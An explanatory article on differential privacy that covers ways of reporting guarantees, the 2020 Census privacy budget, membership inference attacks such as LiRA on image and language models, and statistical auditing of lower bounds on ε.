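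Some mechanisms have no useful μ. If a mechanism publishes one record chosen at random, an attacker who sees Jessie's record in the output knows for certain that she was in the data. The TPR is then above zero at an FPR of zero, which no finite μ permits. No finite μ can be guaranteed either when all that is known about a mechanism is one (ε, δ) pair with δ above zero, because the pair doesn't rule out this kind of failure. Randomised response has a finite μ, but the bound it gives is loose. For the survey with ε = ln 3, the smallest valid μ is 1.35, which allows a TPR of 16% at an FPR of 1%, whereas the true limit is 3%. In such cases Gomez and colleagues recommend reporting the tightest guarantee available, such as a table of the curve, alongside the usual ε.

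### Operationally equivalent ε

A regulator who has learned to think in terms of ε may not know what to make of a μ of 1.57. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, keep the familiar scale and give up the idea of one number for all attacks. They start from the cap that the original guarantee puts on the TPR at a chosen FPR, then find the smallest ε for which pure differential privacy (δ = 0) would allow the same TPR. If the cap at FPR α is g, this operationally equivalent ε is

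ε_α = max{ln(g/α), ln((1 − α)/(1 − g))}.

The two logarithms come from solving the second and third terms of the TPR formula for ε, with δ set to zero. Auditors use the same two expressions to turn an attack's error rates into a lower bound on ε, as Terada and colleagues point out. In an audit, g is a rate from an experiment, whereas here it is a limit from a proof.

The formulas above give these values for the CIFAR-10 model:

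| FPR | Highest TPR, single pair (7.45, 10^-5) | Highest TPR, μ = 1.57 | Operationally equivalent ε, from μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 17% | 1.6% | 5.06 |
| 0.1% | 99.94% | 6.4% | 4.16 |
| 1% | 99.94% | 22% | 3.11 |
| 10% | 99.95% | 61% | 1.81 |
| 50% | 99.97% | 94% | 2.15 |

No single value in the last column describes the model. The column would be constant under pure differential privacy, but with Gaussian noise it rises without limit as the FPR approaches zero, which is why the Gaussian mechanism needs a δ. An equivalent ε of 1.81 at an FPR of 10% means only that, at this FPR, the best attacker does no better than one facing a mechanism with a pure ε of 1.81. It does not mean that the model satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1.81, so the number is not valid in a composition calculation.

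The method avoids the arbitrary choice of δ. Terada and colleagues convert the guarantee of a single Gaussian mechanism to an (ε, δ) pair at several negligibly small values of δ. As δ falls from 10^-6 to 10^-14, ε rises from 3.31 to 5.43, and the TPR that the pair allows at an FPR of 1% rises from 27% to 99.6%. The mechanism's actual maximum TPR at that FPR is 5.3% throughout, so the equivalent ε stays at 1.66.

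The FPR is still a choice, but it has a practical meaning because it sets how many false accusations the attacker can tolerate. To make it harder to pick a flattering value, Terada and colleagues suggest reporting the lowest and highest equivalent ε over a stated range of FPRs. The highest value is always at one end of the range. The lowest is at the FPR where the two logarithms are equal if the range includes that FPR, and otherwise at one end.

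### What 19.61 meant for the 2020 Census

Terada and colleagues developed the method with the U.S. Census in mind. In June 2021, the Census Bureau announced an ε of 19.61 for the redistricting data, the population counts that states use to draw electoral districts (*Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics*, 2021). This total was the sum of 17.14 for the file on persons and 2.47 for the one on housing units. Since e^19.61 is more than 300 million, critics doubted that such a guarantee protected anyone.

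The Bureau did its accounting in zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), not directly in ε. zCDP is related to the Rényi method and uses one number, ρ, to limit the privacy loss at every order, so the Rényi bound at order λ is at most λρ. Values of ρ add up, as Rényi bounds do, so the values of about 2.56 for persons and about 0.07 for housing units give a total of about 2.63.

Terada and colleagues traced how the Bureau got from there to 19.61, using its budget documents and published code. Converting the two parts separately at δ = 10^-10 gives rounded ε values of 17.14 and 2.47, which sum to 19.61. Adding them also doubles δ, to 2 × 10^-10. It is better to add the ρ values first and convert once, which gives an ε of 17.44 at the original δ. The Bureau's budget document lists 17.44, but its public announcement used 19.61.

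The correction barely changes the limit on an attack. At an FPR of 1%, 5% or 10%, the pair with ε = 17.44 still allows a TPR of at least 99.999997%. In a 2022 report for the Bureau, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, searched over pairs with different values of δ and lowered the cap at an FPR of 1% to 99.7%. Calculating the cap directly from ρ, without using a pair, lowers it to 69.8%.

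Terada and colleagues treat the attacker's final guess as an output, which is a single bit, "in" or "out", computed from the released data. The Rényi bounds still hold after post-processing, so they also apply to this guess, which is "in" with probability TPR when the target record is in the data and with probability FPR when it isn't. For a given FPR, each Rényi order gives an upper limit on the TPR, and the lowest of these limits is the cap.

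| FPR | Highest TPR, from ρ = 2.63 | Equivalent ε | TPR, Gaussian approximation | Equivalent ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.8% | 4.25 | 48.7% | 3.89 |
| 5% | 94.7% | 2.94 | 74.2% | 2.70 |
| 10% | 96.2% | 3.18 | 84.4% | 2.13 |

The equivalent ε in the third column falls and then rises because the ratio that determines it changes. At FPRs of 1% and 5%, ε is the logarithm of the ratio of TPR to FPR, for instance ln(0.698/0.01) = 4.25. At 10%, the ratio of the true negative rate to the false negative rate is larger, so ε is ln(0.90/0.038), or about 3.18.

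The last two columns treat the Census noise as ordinary Gaussian noise with μ = √(2ρ), or about 2.29. The Bureau actually added whole-number noise from a discrete Gaussian distribution, and nobody has proved that the approximation gives valid limits for that noise. A simulation in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, with a million samples for each of the two hypotheses, matched the approximation to two decimal places at all three FPRs. The true limits are therefore probably close to the approximate ones and considerably tighter than the proven ones.

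Exact computation may soon remove the need for an approximation. In *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting*, Su, Su and Wang (2026) computed exact curves for another 2020 Census product, the Demographic and Housing Characteristics File (ρ = 4.96). Their method takes about half an hour of processor time for each way of dividing the privacy budget, down from about 1,000 hours, and they ran it on all 946 divisions in the file. They found that the Bureau could have reduced the variance of its noise by 15% to 25% with no loss of privacy. Terada and colleagues would prefer such exact curves to their own approximation if the method also works for the redistricting data.

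Terada and colleagues conclude that the size of 19.61 should not be the main basis for judging the Census. That seems right, because that number reflects two conversions more than it reflects the data. But the replacement values can mislead in the other direction. Although an ε of 2.94 sounds moderate, the proven cap behind it allows an attack that catches almost 95% of members at an FPR of 5%. The three FPRs also don't cover the most cautious attackers. Under the Gaussian approximation, the equivalent ε at an FPR of 0.01% would be about 6.6. All these figures assume that neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one record and agree on everything the Bureau published without noise, including each state's total population and the number of housing units in each block.

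### When a summary ranks mechanisms wrongly

Su and colleagues' result concerns a single mechanism. Agencies also have to choose between mechanisms, and the form of the report can determine which one they choose. Terada and colleagues compare two ways of adding noise to a count that one person can change by 1. The first draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The second draws it from a Gaussian with standard deviation √2. Both have a variance of 2, so they are equally accurate by that measure.

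| FPR | Highest TPR, Laplace | Highest TPR, Gaussian | Equivalent ε, Laplace | Equivalent ε, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 5.3% | 1.000 | 1.662 |
| 5% | 13.6% | 17.4% | 1.000 | 1.248 |
| 10% | 27.2% | 28.3% | 1.000 | 1.040 |
| 25% | 63.2% | 51.3% | 0.928 | 0.719 |
| 50% | 81.6% | 76.0% | 1.000 | 0.735 |

Laplace noise protects better against attackers who tolerate few false positives, and Gaussian noise against those who tolerate many. Neither of the usual summaries shows this. The (ε, δ) pairs are ε = 1 with δ = 0 for Laplace and ε = 4.49 with δ = 10^-10 for Gaussian, so Laplace appears more private at every FPR in the table. The smallest valid μ is 1.03 for Laplace and 0.71 for Gaussian, so Gaussian appears more private at every FPR. Each format is exact or nearly exact for one mechanism and loose for the other.

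Following Gomez and colleagues' own procedure to the end would catch the second error. They list the regret of describing this same Laplace mechanism by μ as 0.037, well over their limit of 0.01, above which they advise reporting something more precise. But they also write that μ values are comparable across any mechanisms regardless of regret, and the Laplace example shows that this is too broad. A smaller μ means a stronger guarantee, but it implies a more private mechanism only if μ fits both mechanisms well. μ fits DP-SGD well with typical settings, and one number that holds at every FPR is then more convenient than a list of equivalent values. Where the fit is poor or the readers think in ε, the equivalent values are safer, as long as the report states the FPRs.

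### Choosing a value of μ

An organisation that adopts μ must also decide how large a μ to accept, but most existing advice is about ε. In *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Kulynych and Honkela (2026) translate this advice into values of μ by looking for the μ that carries the same risk as a given pure ε. They measure risk in three ways: the ratio of TPR to FPR at a fixed FPR, the share of "in" guesses that are correct at a fixed TPR, and the usual ε at a fixed δ.

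The first of these inverts Terada and colleagues' calculation, and the result again depends on the FPR. A pure ε of 1 corresponds to a μ of 0.40 at an FPR of 1%, but only 0.23 at an FPR of 0.001%. The second gives almost the same range, from 0.35 at a TPR of 1% to 0.22 at a TPR of 0.001%. For general use, Kulynych and Honkela recommend dividing ε by 5 to get μ, or by 3 where very improbable events don't matter.

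The cautious rule converts an ε of 1 to a μ of 0.2. At an FPR of 10%, this μ caps the TPR at 14%, while a pure ε of 1 would allow 27%. At an FPR of 0.001%, it limits the ratio of TPR to FPR to about 2.4, just under the pure guarantee's 2.7. At still lower FPRs the ratio can exceed 2.7, because no μ above zero limits it at every FPR. The tables for converting ε to μ also stop at ε = 2, so they offer little support for applying the rule to a model like the CIFAR-10 one. Anything arbitrary in the original advice about ε carries over to the rule.

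### Limits on other attacks

Many people care less about whether an attacker can tell that Jessie was in a dataset than about what the attacker could find out about her. The trade-off curve limits this as well. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, consider three further attacks. In attribute inference, the attacker tries to guess one unknown fact about a person. In reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover the whole record, to within some tolerance. In singling out, the attacker tries to produce a description that fits exactly one person in the data. For all three they prove that

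success rate ≤ 1 − f(baseline),

where f is the trade-off curve and the baseline is the best success rate that the attacker could achieve without seeing the output.

The proof turns each attack into the membership game. Suppose the attacker knows everyone else's records and wants to guess Jessie's postcode from the output. If the mechanism had run without her record, the output would contain nothing about her postcode, so the guess would be right with at most the baseline probability. A correct guess in that case corresponds to a false positive in the membership game. The trade-off curve then limits the probability of a correct guess when her record is included. This limit holds for each postcode she might have and, because the curve is convex, also on average over all of them.

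The TPR caps for the CIFAR-10 model therefore also limit how well an attacker can guess facts about a training example. With μ = 1.57, an attacker who would otherwise guess a fact correctly 1% of the time can be right at most 22% of the time after seeing the model. A baseline of 10% rises to at most 61%. For any baseline, the increase is at most 57 percentage points, which is also the largest possible gap between TPR and FPR. These limits assume an attacker who knows all the other records, so they also cover attackers who know less.

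The curve gives much lower bounds on attack success than older methods. For the state-level part of the 2020 Census data, with an ε of 10.6 at δ = 10^-10, Kulynych and colleagues calculate that the bound on attribute inference's gain over the baseline is more than 99 percentage points under the standard analysis, 73 under a Rényi analysis and 52 under the curve. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews, adding just enough noise to keep any reconstruction attack from gaining more than 15 points. The better calculation alone raised accuracy from 52%, with the noise set by the Rényi analysis, to 70%, with the noise set by the curve.

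The shared formula can be loose for a particular attack. Kulynych and colleagues derive a tighter limit for guessing a yes-or-no attribute when one answer is much more common than the other. They also warn that an organisation could make a release look safer by assuming a baseline that is too low. In the CIFAR-10 example, assuming a 1% baseline would limit the attacker's stated success rate to 22%, but an attacker who had already narrowed the possibilities to ten equally likely ones could reach 61%. The limit that holds for every baseline avoids this problem, and Kulynych and colleagues recommend it for high-risk cases such as the public release of a model.

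## What an attack result measures

The limits in the previous section hold for every possible attack. An attack result gives only the success rate of one attack, with a particular kind of access, against particular models and records, and changing any of these can change the number. For example, *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Meta's auditing software, reports results for two versions of the same attack on an image classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10. The full version guessed membership correctly 57% of the time, and a version that needs less computation did so 52% of the time.

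In the guessing game of section 1, the attacker knows both datasets in full. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) sets out a looser version, which most published attacks follow. The tester trains a model on a random dataset, then flips a coin to pick either a record from that dataset or a fresh record from the same source, and the attacker guesses which kind it is. The attacker can query the model and draw other records from that source, but doesn't know the rest of the training set. Testers usually average the success rate over thousands of records, so the average may be a poor guide to the rate for any one record.

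### From a loss threshold to the likelihood-ratio attack

The simplest attack uses the model's loss. A classifier gives a probability to each possible label, and the loss on a record is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct one. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so the attacker guesses "in" when the loss is below a threshold.

Carlini and colleagues tried this attack on a CIFAR-10 model with 92% test accuracy, trained on 25,000 images, with another 25,000 as non-members. The guesses were right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack should have been most reliable, only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest loss, every image was a non-member. The attack could identify non-members with confidence. It could not do the same for members, because many images are easy, and a good model has a low loss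 on them whether or not it trained on them.

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced, corrects for this by asking what loss to expect on each record. It works as follows:

1. The attacker trains many reference models, also called shadow models, on random samples of similar data, so that half of them include the record.
2. For each reference model, the attacker takes the probability p of the record's correct label and converts it to log(p/(1 − p)). The converted values roughly follow a normal distribution, which the probabilities and losses do not.
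3. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the values from models trained with the record, and another to the values from models trained without it.
4. The attacker computes the same value for the target model and divides its density under the first distribution by its density under the second. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, the guess is "in".

Suppose Jessie's photo is hard to classify. Reference models trained without it give values centred on 1 (a probability of 73%), and models trained with it give values centred on 4 (98%), both with a standard deviation of 1. If the target model's value is 3.9, the ratio is about 67, which is strong evidence that the photo was in the training data. Another photo is so easy to classify that the two distributions are centred on 6 and 6.3. A value of 6.3 then gives a ratio of only 1.05, which is almost no evidence. A loss threshold would wrongly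 rank the easy photo as more likely to have been in the training data, because the target model gives its correct label a probability of 99.8%, compared with 98.0% for Jessie's photo.

No test has a higher TPR at a given FPR than one that thresholds the likelihood ratio (the Neyman–Pearson lemma). LiRA only approximates that test, since it reduces the whole model to one number and assumes normal distributions. It also takes a lot of compute, although one set of reference models can serve every record if each record is in half of the training sets. Carlini and colleagues used 256 models for CIFAR-10, which took about six minutes each. The "offline" version takes less compute. It uses only models trained without the record and measures how unusual the target model's value would be for a non-member.

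### One number for a whole attack

An attack's accuracy is the share of its guesses that are correct, usually measured on equal numbers of members and non-members. With equal numbers, its advantage (TPR − FPR) is twice the accuracy minus 1. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance. All three measures give weight to guesses that a careful attacker would never make. TPR at a low FPR, such as 0.1%, counts only the members the attack can identify while wrongly flagging few non-members.

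In an invented example, two attacks each score 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. Attack A gives very high scores to 100 members and 2 non-members, and scores everyone else at random. Attack B generally gives members slightly higher scores than non-members, but no individual score stands out. The first three rows of the table use a threshold that flags about half of the 20,000 people.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
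|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | 10,049 | 10,049 |
| Accuracy | 50.2% | 50.2% |
| Advantage | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| AUC | 0.505 | 0.503 |
| Members flagged at a threshold that allows 2 false positives | 100 | 2 |

With a strict threshold, attack A identifies 102 people, 98% of them correctly, while attack B identifies 4, half of them correctly. Yet both attacks look useless by the first four measures.

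Real attacks differ in the same way. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Carlini and colleagues, the loss threshold was 59.4% accurate but identified no members at an FPR of 0.1%. An older attack that makes confident guesses only about unusual images was 53.5% accurate but identified 2.2% of members at that FPR. LiRA was only slightly more accurate than the loss threshold, at 63.8%, but identified 8.4%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting TPR at a low FPR and the full curve on logarithmic axes.

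Even a low FPR can produce mostly false accusations if members are rare. Attack A's "in" guesses are right 98% of the time only because half of the candidates are members. If 1% were, the same TPR and FPR would make those guesses right about a third of the time. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, measured this effect on CIFAR-10 models trained with standard techniques against overfitting. They set the threshold using only reference models, because a real attacker doesn't know which of the target's records are members. They aimed for an FPR of 0.001% and got 0.033% on average. The attack's "in" guesses were right 91% of the time if 10% of candidates were members, and 67% if 1% were.

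Most evaluations instead set the threshold using the target model's own members and non-members. When Jebreel and colleagues did this, every "in" guess was right. That result means little, because an FPR of 0.001% allows less than one false positive among at most 30,000 non-members, so the threshold has to exclude them all.

### Average records and the most exposed ones

TPR at a low FPR is still an average over records, so it can miss a person whose membership is obvious. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with a mechanism called "name and shame", which outputs 1 if one particular record is in the dataset and 0 if it isn't. The mechanism fully exposes that person's membership and reveals nothing about anyone else. In an evaluation over 50,000 records, no attack's TPR can exceed its FPR by more than 1/50,000.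 The mechanism looks safer as the dataset grows, even though that person remains fully exposed.

Real models also expose some images far more than others. Aerni and colleagues analysed 20,000 CIFAR-10 models, each trained on a random half of the images, and calculated a separate TPR for every image at an FPR of 0.1%, meaning that the attack wrongly flags that image for at most 1 in 1,000 of the models trained without it. The most exposed image had a TPR of 99.9%, while the usual evaluation, over all images at once, gave 4%. Even an evaluation restricted to the 500 most exposed images gave only 63%, because exposure falls quickly from one image to the next. The most exposed images were mislabelled or odd, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land.

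Few testers can train 20,000 models. Aerni and colleagues suggest planting 500 canaries that resemble the most exposed records and training 64 models, each on a random half of the canaries. This gives 32,000 guesses, enough to measure an FPR of 0.1%. The canaries must also differ from each other, because a model trained on many images of boats on land will learn their common pattern, and each image will stand out less. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, randomly mislabelled images gave almost the same curve as the most exposed real image.

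Pooling scores from many records also distorts the average. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that using one threshold for all records fixes only the average of their individual FPRs. At a pooled FPR of 1%, the attack may wrongly flag some non-members as members far more than 1% of the time and others almost never. In their experiments, pooling raw LiRA scores overstated the average TPR. They correct this by rescaling each record's scores so that non-member scores have the same distribution for every record, which brought the estimate close to the true average with as few as 64 reference models.

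Jälkö and colleagues also found that testers overstate exposure when they draw all their training sets from one limited pool. The sets overlap, so the models vary less than they would with fresh data. If each set is half of the pool, the variance from sampling the data is only about half what it would be with fresh data. If that were the only source of variation, a true AUC of 0.69 would be measured as 0.76. The overlap does not reduce the variance from other randomness in training, so doubling the total variance can overcorrect, as it did on a dataset of census records.

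This second bias matters when estimating what a realistic attacker could do. It does not invalidate a comparison with a differential privacy guarantee, which already covers an attacker who knows all the other records. The guarantee also applies to each record separately. If a separate coin flip decides whether each record is included, rates pooled across records must also satisfy the guarantee, but attacking the most exposed record is a much stricter test of it.

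### Heuristic defences tested on exposed records

Aerni and colleagues used their canaries to re-evaluate five kinds of method that have no proof of privacy. Four are privacy defences of a type that usually aims for better accuracy than DP-SGD while still stopping practical attacks. The fifth, learning image features without labels (SimCLR and MoCo in the table), is not explicitly a defence, but they included it to show how a standard attack can miss leakage. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, first for standard LiRA on random images, then for an attack and canaries chosen to suit each method.

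| Defence | How it works | Test accuracy | TPR, random images | TPR, canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Randomises the probabilities but keeps the order of the labels | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | Keeps the training loss above a set level | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | Teaches a final model using predictions from models that did not train on the example | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
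| SimCLR | Learns image features without labels | 88.2% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| MoCo | Learns image features without labels | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| DFKD | Trains the final model on synthetic images | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, ε above 3,000 | Clips gradients and adds a little noise | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, ε above 10^8 | Clips gradients and adds very little noise | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
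| None | | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100% |

DFKD had the lowest TPR of the heuristic defences on random images and the second highest on canaries. Its final model never trained on a mislabelled image, so the wrong labels must have passed through the synthetic images. SELENA's TPR was 13.8% for mislabelled images alone and 52.7% when each had a near-duplicate in the training data. Models trained on the wrong label can pass it on when they help to label the near-duplicate for the final model.

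Aerni and colleagues also had to change the attack for HAMP, which hides the probabilities that LiRA needs. They queried the model on 18 shifted or flipped versions of each image and recorded only whether the predicted label was correct.

Surprisingly, DP-SGD did better against the attacks than heuristic defences of similar accuracy, even though its proven bounds were far too large to be meaningful. It lost this advantage when Aerni and colleagues raised its accuracy to 91.8%, and the TPR on canaries rose to 63.2%. The comparison covers only one dataset, and the attacks on SimCLR and MoCo had access to the internal feature extractor, whereas the attack on DP-SGD used the standard method on the final model. Stronger attacks on any of these defences may exist.

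Later work has found both lower average exposure and very high individual exposure. Jebreel and colleagues reduced LiRA's average TPR at 0.1% FPR on CIFAR-10 from 10.3% to 2.7% just by using more of the usual techniques against overfitting. Starting from a model pretrained on other images reduced it to 0.5%. Test accuracy also improved, from 93.6% to 94.1% and then 97.0%. But these TPRs are averages over the whole dataset, like the low figures for DFKD and RelaxLoss.

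Individual exposure matters most where membership in the training data is itself sensitive. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, give the example of a model that predicts how well cancer immunotherapy will work, where everyone in the training data has cancer. Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* reports that earlier studies of medical models had found attacks no better than chance, but had measured only the average risk across patients. Knolle and colleagues measured the risk for each patient, using seven large clinical datasets that included medical images, electrocardiograms and health records. Attacks on the most exposed patients succeeded almost without error, as Nature Asia's *医療用AIモデルがもたらすプライバシー上のリスク* (2026) reports. The number of highly exposed patients grew with the model's capacity, and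 patients from groups with little representation in the data were disproportionately among them.

### Membership tests on language models

Attacks on large language models are harder to evaluate, because training even one reference model can be prohibitively expensive. Many researchers therefore tested cheaper attacks on existing models. They didn't control what those models had trained on, so they treated text from before a model's training cutoff as members and newer text as non-members. Several reported an AUC of around 0.8.

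These tests were confounded because old and new text differ in ways unrelated to training. If an article mentions an election held after the cutoff, an attack can classify it as a non-member without learning anything from the model. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) notes that such attacks often barely beat chance in controlled tests, and cites *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) among the papers that showed this. These results left open whether the attacks were too weak or the models leaked little about which texts they were trained on.

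Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random halves of fixed collections of web text, so members and non-members came from the same source. They ran LiRA with 128 reference models for each target. For models that saw each text once, with the amount of text matched to the size of the model, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70, which is clearly better than chance but not impressive. Larger models were not consistently more vulnerable to the attack.

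Training on the same text more than once made the attack more successful. The attack had an AUC of 0.62 on a 44-million-parameter model after one pass through its data. The AUC was 0.74 with two passes through half as much text, which kept the amount of training the same. It was 0.80 on a 140-million-parameter model after ten passes.

Even with an AUC below 0.7, an attacker could still identify a few texts with confidence, as in the invented example above. In one 140-million-parameter model, though, 287 of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores were non-members. Longer texts and texts used late in training tended to be more exposed. For many others, changing the random order of the training data could flip the attack's guess. These models are small by current standards, so the figures may not apply to the largest ones.

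### Detecting membership and extracting text

In membership inference, the attacker already has a text and tries to determine whether the model trained on it. In extraction, the attacker tries to make the model produce training text that the attacker doesn't have. An attacker can do this by generating many candidate texts and using membership inference to pick out the ones the model trained on. Carlini and colleagues point out that the membership inference must then produce very few false positives.

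Being able to identify a text as training data does not imply being able to extract it. LiRA correctly identified 713 of those 1,000 highest-scoring texts as training data. Hayes and colleagues estimated how likely the model was to produce the next 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each of the 713 when given the first 50. None was practical to extract, because even the easiest would take an attacker about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of seeing the right continuation, or roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance per attempt.

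Conversely, an attacker may be able to extract text without being able to tell whether a particular page containing it was in the training data. A model may complete a well-known poem or a standard software licence because hundreds of web pages contain it, even if the model was never trained on the page under test.

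## Turning attack results into a lower bound on ε

Section 1 gave two inequalities that limit every attack on a differentially private mechanism: TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ for "in" guesses and TNR ≤ e^ε · FNR + δ for "out" guesses. Solving them for ε gives two lower bounds:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR) and ε ≥ ln((TNR − δ)/FNR).

Both must hold, so the tester uses the larger value. With δ = 10^-5, an attack with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 2% gives 3.22 from its "in" guesses and 0.67 from its "out" guesses. The "out" formula is more useful for an attack that wrongly labels many non-members "in" but rarely misses a member. Modi and colleagues prove that the best value always occurs at one of the original thresholds, so mixing several thresholds at random can't give a higher one.

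### Allowing for chance

The formulas use the attack's true error rates, but a tester can only estimate these from counts. Suppose the tester trains 200 models without the canary and 200 with it, and the attack flags 4 of the first group and 100 of the second. The observed rates are 2% and 50%, but the true FPR could easily be 3% or 4%, and the lower bound on ε is sensitive to such differences.

The usual remedy is to replace each rate with a Clopper–Pearson confidence limit, calculated directly from the binomial distribution. If the true FPR were 5.04%, 200 models would produce 4 or fewer false positives only 2.5% of the time, so 5.04% is the 97.5% upper limit. The same reasoning gives a lower limit of 42.9% for the TPR. Each limit is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so both are right at least 95% of the time. The certified lower bound is ln(0.429/0.0504), or about 2.14, compared with the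 raw value of 3.22.

With the subscripts L and U for lower and upper limits, the full formula is

ε_L = max{0, ln((TPR_L − δ)/FPR_U), ln((TNR_L − δ)/FNR_U)}.

*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2025) gives an equivalent version. For x false positives among n models, FPR_U is the 97.5th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x, which standard statistics packages can compute.

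The confidence level also depends on how the tester chose the attack. The formal procedure, as Modi and colleagues set it out, is as follows:

1. Train a set of models with and without the canary, use them to choose the test (for instance, a threshold on the loss), and discard them.
2. Train fresh models, apply the chosen test to them without changes, and count the errors.
3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson limits.
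4. Convert the limits to ε.

*Canaries in the Bank* applies this procedure to Private Evolution, a method of generating synthetic text. Users' devices vote for the candidate texts that most resemble their own data, and a server sees only noisy vote totals. Simulating a round of voting takes much less computation than training a model, so the auditors could run a million trials with the target user and a million without. They fixed the threshold on separate data and tested five canaries per attack. Because they reported only the highest of the five results, they allowed each canary an error probability of 1% instead of 5%. Their strongest attack gave a lower bound on ε of 1.11, compared with a proven upper bound of 1.695. They did not correct for having tried eight attacks, so the 95% confidence applies to each attack separately and not to the best of the eight.

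### The ceiling set by the number of models

If the attack makes no mistakes on 200 models of each kind, the raw formula divides by zero and gives an infinite ε. But an attack with a true FPR of 1.83% would have a 2.5% chance of producing no false positives in 200 models, and the true TPR could likewise be as low as 98.17%. The certified bound is therefore ln(0.9817/0.0183), or about 4.0. One false positive and one missed member would reduce it to about 3.6.

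No audit of this size can certify an ε above 4.0 with these formulas, even if the mechanism publishes the canary. This maximum grows only logarithmically with the number of models. It is about 5.6 with 1,000 models per side, and certifying an ε of 8 requires about 11,000 per side. Modi and colleagues trained 400 models for each audit, using 5 to 20 GPUs for 5 to 30 hours. Certifying an ε of 8 would require 55 times as many models.

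Even that assumes a perfect attack, which a mechanism with a true ε of 8 may not permit. For the CIFAR-10 model of De and colleagues, which has a proven ε of 7.45, the best possible attack would correctly flag about 63 of 200 models trained with the canary and produce 4 false positives. That result would certify a lower bound of about 1.6. An attack could demonstrate an ε of 7.45 only at an FPR of about 1 in 60 million (section 3), and no tester could train enough models to measure a rate that low.

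Very small counts are unreliable for the same reason. With 10,000 models per side, 1 false positive and 11 true positives give a raw ε of 2.4, but the certified value is zero because the confidence intervals for the two rates overlap.

### Choosing the threshold on the evaluation data

Holding back models to choose the test requires a lot of extra computation, and many auditors don't do it. They compute a bound at every threshold on the same set of models and report the highest. Each bound is valid on its own, but the highest tends to come from the threshold where random error inflated the attack's result most. With twenty independent tests, each with a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 64%. Thresholds on the same scores are closely related, so the effect is smaller but not negligible.

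*Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* measures the effect on simulated Gaussian mechanisms, where the true μ is known and the attack is the best possible. For μ = 2, the reported bound exceeded the true value in 9% of audits with 1,000 samples per side and in 19% with 10,000, although the stated confidence level allowed only 5%. The rate rose with more data because the bounds moved closer to the true value, so a small upward error was more likely to push them above it.

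Estimated error rates scatter around the μ-GDP curve, so taking the largest μ across thresholds selects the estimate that is highest by chance. Some auditors have defended this practice because every threshold on the curve implies the same μ, but that is true only of the exact error rates.

There are several ways to correct for the choice without training a second set of models:

- **Bonferroni correction.** The tester fixes a list of thresholds in advance and divides the permitted error among them. With 100 thresholds, the certified value in the example above falls from 2.14 to about 1.5.
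- **A uniform band.** The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality gives a margin that holds at all thresholds at once. With 200 models per side the margin is 9.6 percentage points on each error rate, which reduces the certified value to about 1.2. It is especially wasteful at low FPRs, where the margin can be many times the rate itself.
- **Five-fold selection.** The tester chooses a threshold on one fifth of the scores and computes a bound on the rest, repeats this for each fifth, and reports the highest of the five bounds. Each bound must hold with 99% confidence, so that all five hold together with 95%.

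The paper on selection bias recommends five-fold selection as a default. It also warns that testers must commit to a method before seeing the scores, because reporting the best of several valid bounds is another form of selection.

The paper also recomputes the bounds from three published audit methods that train many models. In each pair of figures in the table, the left one uses the original rule and the right one uses the best valid alternative. Both are averages over 16 repetitions.

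| Audit | Proven ε = 1 | Proven ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker sees every step | 0.54, corrected 0.04 | 3.11, corrected 1.84 |
| Attacker sees the final model, trained from worst-case starting weights | 0.63, corrected 0.16 | 3.47, corrected 2.74 |
| Attacker sees the final model and dictates the canary's gradients | 0.72, corrected 0.49 | 3.31, corrected 3.01 |

The first row matters most for the common belief that the proofs for DP-SGD are nearly tight. At proven ε values of 4, 8 and 16, the audit in that row originally measured 78% to 88% of the proven value, but the corrected figures are 46% to 75%.

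The true bias is probably above zero but smaller than these figures. In the simulations, the valid methods gave bounds above the true value in fewer than 0.5% of audits, when 5% is permitted, so they are more cautious than they need to be. Better statistical methods could recover part of the loss. One older audit had already used a valid method, and switching it to five-fold selection raised its bounds by up to 40%.

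### Assuming a Gaussian trade-off curve

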